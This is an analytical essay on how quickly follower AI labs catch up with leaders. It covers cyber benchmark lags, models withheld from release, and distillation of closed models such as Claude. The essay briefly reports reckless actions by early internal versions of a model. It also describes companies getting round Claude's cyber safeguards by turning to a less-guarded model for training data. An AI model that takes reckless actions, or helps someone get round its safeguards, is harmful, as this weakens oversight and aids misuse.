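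The fairest comparison uses one evaluator and one model. CAISI, which had put GLM-5.2 six months behind in general, found that it matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber ability, so its cyber lag was two months shorter than its general lag. Epoch AI's figures suggest a longer lag on cyber, but they describe different models five months apart, and the difference almost disappears under strict matching. These results don't support a general claim that followers are slower to catch up on cyber.

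GLM-5.2's lag in cyber capabilities was short, but it was still much less capable than the leading model. In CAISI's July evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The leaders had jumped ahead in April, and Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. GLM-5.2's lag was short because it had matched a model from before that jump.

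### Why a high-ranking model can trail on cyber

Every strong model gets nearly full marks on some science and mathematics tests, which narrows the gaps between models' general averages. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was within two points of Mythos Preview on one science test and one mathematics test, but Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on PortBench.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, its chance of completing the attack is *p*³². A model with *p* = 0.99 finishes about 72% of the time, while one with *p* = 0.93 finishes about 10% of the time. The two models would look similar on a test of single steps, but their results on the whole attack would be close to those of the best American models and Kimi K3, respectively, on The Last Ones. Real steps vary in difficulty and models can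 retry them, so this example shows only how such a gap could arise.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* supports this explanation. Kimi K3 did well on short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage scenarios, which closed models had begun solving only in early 2026. It had no confirmed success on the hardest set, which requires models to find new flaws in real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability and efficiency over long tasks than to basic security knowledge. AISI is more cautious about interpreting its own network test, because it can't tell from a model's progress whether the model stalled for lack of hacking skill or planning ability.

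Tuning to popular tests may also contribute. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects Moonshot of doing this with Kimi K3, though he co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as another possible cause.

A developer can also concentrate on a few skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 came second on a set of difficult software projects, but adds that this does not make it as strong as the leader overall. Z.ai had focused the model on coding and security. That focus might make a model lag less on cyber than it does on average, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

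### Whether the tests underrate open models

A model's score depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may process and produce. A study by Lyptus Research shows how large this effect can be. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm measured how long the cyber tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate take humans. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

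OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that this rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the model's failures with ten million. That increase is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate, which is longer than any of the cyber lags in the table above.

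Evaluators could therefore produce almost any lag by giving the leading model a higher token limit. AISI gave open and closed models the same limits, but a tight limit could still hurt open models more if they use tokens less efficiently. AISI checked this by raising the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones, so token limits are a poor explanation for the lag of four to five months on those tasks.

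A better objection is weak elicitation, meaning that the testers may not have found the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. AISI made no special effort to find them for the open models and says it probably underestimated those models slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A developer who knows the model well, or an attacker with months to work on it, could presumably find similar improvements on cyber tasks.

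Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token network run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper models. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, ten independent attempts would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, similar to a single attempt by the best American models. But repeated failures might alert a real defender, and the simulated network has no penalty for setting off alarms.

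The evaluators also switched off the leading models' external safeguards, which block many cyber requests in the public versions. This makes these models look stronger than they are for ordinary customers, but it is the right choice for judging concentration because the company that owns a model can use it without those safeguards.

### If followers were slower at AI research

A longer lag on AI research would be more serious than a longer lag on hacking, because it could lengthen all the others. Suppose followers are *g* months behind in general and *r* months behind in acquiring AI that speeds up research by a factor of *s*. The leader works at the higher speed for *r* months before followers can do the same. By then its lead has grown from *g* to *g* + (*s* − 1)*r* months' worth of progress at the old speed. Once followers also work at the higher speed, the general lag settles at

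(*g* + (*s* − 1)*r*) / *s*.

If *g* and *r* are both four months and *s* is 2, the general lag stays at four months. If *r* is ten months instead, the general lag rises to seven months, and the capability gap grows from four months' worth of ordinary progress to 14. The larger the speed-up, the closer the general lag comes to the lag on AI research.

The usual measurements would show this late. In the example with *r* at ten months, followers spend the first four months reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up, so the measured lag stays at four months during that period. The capability gap starts widening immediately if the leader releases its improved models, but an analyst who tracked only the lag would conclude that diffusion had not slowed.

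The example assumes that the speed-up arrives all at once and that followers eventually get the same benefit. Followers would fall less far behind if they learned from the leader's publications or outputs, but those with fewer chips might never work as fast.

Evidence about how well followers can do AI research is indirect. Clark describes two demonstrations that Moonshot published for Kimi K3. In one, the model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips. Moonshot says this compiler matched or beat established ones on the tests it supported. In the other, Kimi K3 designed a chip for a very small AI model in 48 hours without help. Moonshot chose both examples, and Clark notes that the company did not report using such work to train Kimi K3.

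PortBench is a more independent measure of programming skill, which AI research needs, and GLM-5.2 was far behind the leaders on it. But PortBench tests rewriting existing programs, which takes little of the judgement needed to choose experiments. A better test would give leaders' and followers' models the same unpublished research problems and the same computing power. Even that would cover only the models outsiders can access, and a company may use a stronger one for its own research.

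## Adding the time models spend unreleased

The lags given so far start on the day a leader released or announced a model. By then the leader had already been using it, sometimes for months. The exclusive window is the whole period in which only the leader has a capability, and it has two parts:

exclusive window = time unreleased + release lag.

Suppose a leader's staff start using a model in January, the public gets it in April, and a follower releases an equally capable model in August. The release lag is four months, but the leader's exclusive window is seven months because it starts when the staff get the model.

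Holding a model back can even make the release lag look shorter. Suppose a follower doing its own research reaches the leader's level eight months after the leader did. Analysts will measure a lag of seven months if the leader releases its model after one month, but only three if it waits five. Diffusion would look more than twice as fast, even though the leader had the capability to itself for eight months either way. A follower that relies on distillation can't start copying until it has access to the model, so each month the leader waits adds a month to the time it has the capability to itself.

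Followers may also use their models privately before releasing them. If the leader and the follower both wait three months, the two delays cancel and the release lag equals the time the leader was alone. The formula therefore overstates the window by however long the follower kept its model private.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's internal systems, a check it had never run before. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, but offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. This restricted access is closer to private use than to a public release, because Anthropic decided who could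 use the model and for what.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public in the meantime, but both were less capable than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next generation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from a graph of Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anyone who looked only at public models in March would have missed this eight-point gain. Anthropic had previously needed about six months to gain that much.

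Anthropic released the next model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got the model back on 1 July. Some sources date the release to July, but Raschka's day counts also imply 9 June. The same counts put the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 was leading his index by 3 December.

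Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners, but filters send most of Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers therefore got the new model's general abilities in June, but not its hacking skills.

### A worked example

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored higher than Fable 5 on the index Raschka used. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had only matched a closed model from before Fable 5. If no other open-weight model passed Fable 5 between those two releases, the window for this level of general capability closed on 4 November. The date it opened is less certain.

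| Possible start of the window | Days until 4 November |
|---|---|
| 24 February: Anthropic staff get an early Mythos Preview | 253 |
| 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 211 |
| 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 148 |

The last row is the release lag, just under five months. Counting from 24 February adds 105 days and brings the window to 253 days, or more than eight months. The dispute over Fable 5's release date doesn't change this total. If the release date were 1 July, the release lag would fall to 126 days and the time unreleased would rise to 127.

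The estimate depends on the start date. The version that staff received in February may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the company may have reached Fable 5's exact level only later in the spring. But widespread internal use began on 24 February, and the people training the model could presumably use it sooner. Seven to eight months is a reasonable estimate if Mythos Preview counts as the same level, and the release lag of five months is a lower limit.

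The cyber calculation leaves out Fable 5's release because the model's filters kept its hacking skills from the public. Anthropic researchers likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview about five months after the April announcement. Adding the 42 days of earlier internal use gives a window of nearly six and a half months.

Another developer may have matched Anthropic during that time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump on AISI's cyber tests in April. If it counts as a match, Anthropic was alone at this level of hacking skill for at most a little over two months, from 24 February to the end of April. The longer figures measure how long only a few closed developers had the ability before anyone could download a model with it.

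Mythos Preview spent six weeks in private use and a total of three and a half months out of public reach, including the restricted period. Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months in May. Adding either figure to that lag would give about five and a half or seven and a half months. This adjustment is rough because it relies on one company's handling of one model.

### OpenAI's unreleased models

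On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoner not trained specifically for mathematics, so the proof was a sign of wider ability. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that the public could not use the model. OpenAI must have had it before 20 May, since outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, but the announcement does not give the date OpenAI first used it.

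When OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September, it already had a much better model internally. The model tracker *GPT 6* dates the release, initially to partners, to 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started work two days earlier on unsolved Millennium Prize problems, using an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". By 8 September that model had proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time.

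In an earlier case, in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that the company did not expect to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said that people at frontier labs usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", although this result had surprised many of them too.

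A dated result shows only that the model existed by then, so it gives a minimum for the time the model spent unreleased. Calculating even that minimum requires knowing when a public model reached the same level. None of these announcements identifies such a model, so they can't give a complete window like the one for Fable 5.

### Why companies wait

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous models, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic was therefore largely free to decide how long to keep the model unreleased.

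The company attributes the wait for Fable 5 to building safeguards. In the month before launch, it doubled the staff working on them. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of blocked behaviour.

Cost may also have contributed. Fable 5 launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic still intended to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once the company had enough computing capacity. A company that expects a cheaper model of similar ability within a few months has less reason to sell the expensive one widely.

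Governments can also delay a model's general release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only as a limited preview while it worked with the US administration on a process for releasing future models.

Competitive motives are harder to document because companies have little reason to admit them. Withholding a model prevents rivals from distilling it, while its developer can still use it for research. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 that divert requests for help building frontier language models. It said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but the restriction also suits its commercial interests.

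Anthropic's reasons for not releasing a model it calls Model 2 are just as unclear. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The commentary suggests that Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. Each explanation has different implications for concentration, and the scores can't distinguish between them.

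Delaying a release has drawbacks even when the reasons for it are good. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand the technology and react in time, and that public release reduces the concentration of power by giving more people access. This argument conflicts with Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos Preview, because the delay that gave defenders time to prepare also extended Anthropic's lead.

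### Whether unreleased models are ready to use

A sceptic could reply that the time unreleased should not count in full, because a model in the laboratory may be unfinished or too expensive to run widely. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the olympiad model was still under development and that a "much better version" would follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*. He added that public releases need a high level of polish. Anthropic also describes reckless actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview. Relying on such a model for a delicate operation would be a considerable risk.

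The reply is weaker for models that a company's staff already use in their work. Anthropic reports extensive internal use of Mythos 5 before release, although it judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Much of the polish that customers expect, such as filters against misuse and a low price, matters little to the developer.

High running costs are also less of an obstacle to a model's owner than to the public. OpenAI spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. Few customers would pay that much for one answer, but a company can afford it for a goal it values enough. Because cost limits how many tasks a leading company can give an unreleased model, it is more of a barrier to replacing a whole workforce than to carrying out one concentrated project.

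A fair correction would count unreleased time from the date staff could use the model for serious work, which may be later than its first successful test. For Mythos Preview, that date was probably between 24 February and 7 April, which is why the estimate above is a range.

### What outsiders can find out

System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and risks, are the best public source of dates, but they come out late. Anthropic published the 24 February start date of the Mythos Preview window 42 days afterwards, so only the company and people it had confided in could have tracked the window from the start. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions internal use but gives no start date.

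Risk reports can reveal models that have no system card, as Anthropic's did with Model 2, but they are also delayed. The August report described the situation as of 15 July. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* compared it with released models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioning only in passing that both American companies were building newer systems. Anthropic already had Model 2 by then, so the comparison could not show how far Moonshot was behind the actual frontier.

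Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of faster progress. Other readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. A developer could let them calculate the time unreleased by publishing, for every major model, the date staff first used it for real work and the date it reached the level of the released version.

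## Judging how much distillation transfers

Withholding a model also stops rivals from distilling it. How much this slows them depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation, which outsiders struggle to measure because developers rarely disclose what they trained on. Experiments show that distillation produces large gains on narrow skills. Across a broad range of abilities, the best available estimate is that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably less than tenfold.

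### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer starts by collecting prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and keeps the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if available. It then discards poor responses, such as solutions with a wrong final answer, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest word by word.

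AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected and translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

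Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and training strengthens whatever led to success. A student that has seen only its teacher's text has had no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher can also help at this stage by giving feedback on text the student wrote, as *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that developers with few chips will probably still have to run large-scale reinforcement learning themselves, because copying alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task.

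### Probabilities and plain text

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained students to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. If the teacher gives option *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, training minimises

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

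which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The unlikely options carry information too. An image model that is almost sure it sees a car may still consider a lorry far more likely than a carrot, and this tells the student something about what cars look like.

Hinton and his colleagues made these small probabilities easier to learn from by dividing the model's raw scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 1% when *T* is 1, and about 64%, 24% and 12% when *T* is 3.

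An outsider who queries a closed model normally gets only the text. If the teacher wrote token *y*, the student can be trained only to minimise −log *q*ᵧ. Averaged over many samples, this is the same target as before (with *T* at 1), but each sample is a noisy version of it. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 60%, an outsider would need about 100 responses to estimate that figure to within roughly five percentage points for one position in one text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probabilities directly.

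Distillation works much better when the teacher's text includes its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. After training on questions and final answers alone, the model solved 3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. After training on worked solutions from small or mid-range OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, it solved 52% to 55%.

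The gain was much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where the score rose from 11% to between 12% and 16%. Some of the GSM8K gain may come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form, because the untrained model scored below 1%. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than the full text.

### From imitating style to copying reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters thought the models' answers were competitive with ChatGPT's. More targeted tests found almost no improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, because the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge.

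DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025, when it used its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
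| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of the score of its teacher, R1, on MATH but only 36% on AIME. Its GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because guessing among the four options would give 25%. The student scored about nine points above chance, while R1 scored more than 46 points above. The MATH result alone would therefore make the student seem much closer to R1 than it was on the other two tests.

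DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training of these students on about 800,000 written samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, whereas Epoch AI says in a footnote to its essay that they had access to R1's full probabilities. On DeepSeek's account, the experiment is a reasonable guide to what outsiders could do with text, but DeepSeek owned the teacher and could collect all its reasoning.

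DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher model. The resulting model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 73% for the distilled model of the same size.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI compared R1's students with other models to estimate how much more pre-training (the initial training on huge amounts of text) would have produced the same scores. By this measure, distillation cut the compute required several-fold for GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude for MATH. The large difference between the two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to how much compute distillation saves across all abilities.

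Evidence on broader abilities is limited. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

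These cases measure different savings, one in training data and the other in parameters. Epoch AI's author tentatively concludes from them that a follower could get very close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If the saving were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as much as a rival that had 40% of it and didn't use distillation. Savings could be much larger for a company that wanted only a few narrow skills, which is troubling if those skills include hacking.

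Epoch AI warns that distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. This is another reason lags measured on popular tests may understate the real lag.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. According to *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Lu and Liu (2026) found that making the teacher larger or training it for longer can stop helping the student and can even make the student worse. A small student may not be able to reproduce what a very capable teacher does. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that this effect varied between tasks, and that on some tasks at least one student ended up worse than before distillation.

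How much a student gains also depends on the kind of teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained students with fewer than a billion parameters to summarise and classify text. A student of a reasoning model scored 75 on summaries, while a student of an equally large non-reasoning model scored 57, no better than an untrained student. A third, larger teacher produced the best classifier but not the best summariser. A follower with access to several leaders' models could therefore gain more than from the best one alone.

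These experiments used small students, so they provide little evidence about distillation by a developer like Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size is much less likely to be too small to learn from its teacher. The more likely limits are the number of responses its developer can collect, the skills those responses cover, and whether they include the teacher's reasoning.

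### Anthropic's February account

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to train competing models without permission, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Main skills targeted |
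|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

MiniMax's share was large enough to matter for training. Epoch AI estimates that 10 million exchanges, at about 10,000 tokens each, would provide 100 billion tokens of text, whereas DeepSeek needed only about four billion to train the models it distilled from R1. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

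DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, but that count may understate the value of its share. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and developers can use such grades to guide reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence, partly by matching request data to particular researchers or product plans. It hasn't published the underlying records, and it competes with all three companies. It also supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue that Chinese progress doesn't show those limits have failed.

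The weakest part of the account is its claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges shows how much text a company collected, but not how much its model improved. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) adds that distillation produced significant gains in Anthropic's own experiments with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it doesn't give the size of those gains.

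### Whether Moonshot distilled Fable

According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, but Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Fable to build K3. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* notes that Kratsios published no evidence.

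*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days after Fable went public on 1 July. Other critics objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, but this has no bearing on whether Moonshot used it.

Xian's count leaves out Fable's first release on 9 June, three days before Anthropic suspended access. K3 was announced 37 days after that release, and Fable was available for about 18 of those days. Even 37 days is almost certainly too short to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but it could be long enough to add some of Fable's responses in a late round of fine-tuning, especially for a company that already had a system for collecting them. The short interval makes it unlikely that Fable was a major source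 of K3's ability, but doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

Anthropic's September report supports a different accusation. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved some of the results and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. But the only attempts to distill Fable that the report describes came from another company, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

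A September advisory from three US security agencies also describes Moonshot using models older than Fable. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say Moonshot had been collecting millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025. The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six Chinese companies it names build their models.

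Nathan Lambert disagreed in his newsletter Interconnects a few days after K3's announcement, arguing that distilling American models had contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. He credited Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods and quoted its claim that K3's design and training were about 2.5 times as efficient as those of its predecessor, Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes two changes to the architecture and a system that activates only 16 of the model's 896 specialised components, or "experts", at a time. Moonshot could not have copied these features from Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't show how to build it.

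This is good evidence that Moonshot did a lot of the work itself, but the company could still have relied heavily on distillation. The new architecture mainly made pre-training more efficient, whereas copied answers and reasoning are most useful in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, write code and act as an agent.

*On Kimi K3* calls the model "somewhat distilled" and judges its post-training closer to the frontier than its pre-training. Training on another model's reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would a talented post-training team without enough chips for more pre-training.

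K3 also learned from Moonshot's own models. Independent notes on its technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, describe training nine expert models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one. So signs of distillation in K3 are not enough to show that it learned from an American model.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips in Thailand. If it did, Lambert's explanation is more plausible, because a company with more chips can do more of its own training. The wider dispute remains unsettled. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reports.

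Moonshot very probably used Claude's output in training its models, and Fable was probably a minor source at most. We don't know how much worse K3 would have been without Claude. The best test would be to retrain the same model without Claude's output, but only Moonshot could do that, and it has little reason to publish the result.

### Safeguards and the cyber gap

Kimi K3 was close to the leaders on general tests but far behind on hacking, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. A model trained on Claude's public responses would therefore get many examples of general knowledge, programming and agent work, but few of advanced hacking. The government tests were run with those filters off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

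Z.ai's experience supports part of this explanation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect examples of Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards made the responses less useful. It then turned to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2 had in government tests. But Z.ai had also concentrated its own training on security, so the improvement may not have come from the other company's model.

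Some evidence also goes against the hypothesis. Anthropic says its own research showed that distillation could help a model gain dangerous cyber and biological abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. Filters therefore can't fully prevent these abilities from transferring, though a student model could still learn less about hacking than about ordinary programming.

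Followers also trail on difficult work that no filter blocks, such as the program-rewriting tasks in PortBench, so they could trail by a lot on hacking tests even without filters. Filters probably widened K3's gap on those tests somewhat, but the model's unreliability on long tasks could account for much of it.

If filters do have this effect, distillation spreads abilities unevenly. Followers would quickly catch up on the skills that leaders sell to everyone but stay further behind on the ones they restrict for safety reasons, which include some of the most useful for seizing power.

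### The leader's control over its students

Distillation requires access to the teacher model. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it had offered to the general public. Leading developers can also make distillation harder without withdrawing a model, for example by hiding its full reasoning. In April, Kratsios predicted that distilled models might not keep their abilities as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

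This weakens the argument that the threat of being copied limits what a leader can do with its advantage. To the extent that rivals rely on distillation, a leader that intended to abuse its position could reduce that threat by first ending sales of its best model. Lags measured while leaders sell their models widely may therefore underestimate how long rivals would need to catch up after a leader cut them off.

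How much longer followers would need without distillation depends on how much it contributes, which is disputed. Suppose a follower's training takes two months with distillation. If distillation saves three-quarters of the compute, the same training would take eight months without it on the same chips, so the lag would grow by six months. If distillation saves only a fifth, the training would take two and a half months without it, and the lag would grow by about two weeks. Epoch AI's judgement is closer to the first case, and Lambert's view of K3 is closer to the second.

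A leader would also have trouble cutting off every follower. If it withholds a model, it loses customers, and followers can still use the text they have already collected. They can also turn to another company's model, as Z.ai did, or to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. These alternatives help a follower match what several developers can already do, but they help much less when only one company's model has an ability, which is when that company's lead is most dangerous.

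Cutting followers off from distillation could lengthen a leader's advantage at first but leave it with more capable rivals later. bayesiansapien (2026) summarises an argument by the investor Kevin Xu that, if Chinese companies are addicted to distillation, a crackdown would force them to master frontier methods themselves. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers also warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

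## Judging how far followers can catch up by their own work

A leading developer can stop rivals from distilling its best model by withdrawing it from sale, but it can't stop them from doing their own research. In two cases with well-established dates, small or poorly funded teams came close to matching a breakthrough within four to seven months, using mostly their own work. Followers' ability to keep doing this depends mainly on how much computing power they have. Any benefit to the public also depends on followers continuing to publish their model weights.

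### How ideas reach followers

Published methods are the easiest to trace. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a way for a model to handle long texts with less compute. According to Interconnects, academics did much of the work in this line of research, and Moonshot published its own variant, which was part of Kimi K3 by mid-2026.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Epoch AI gives the example of moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the richest companies can outbid the others for staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

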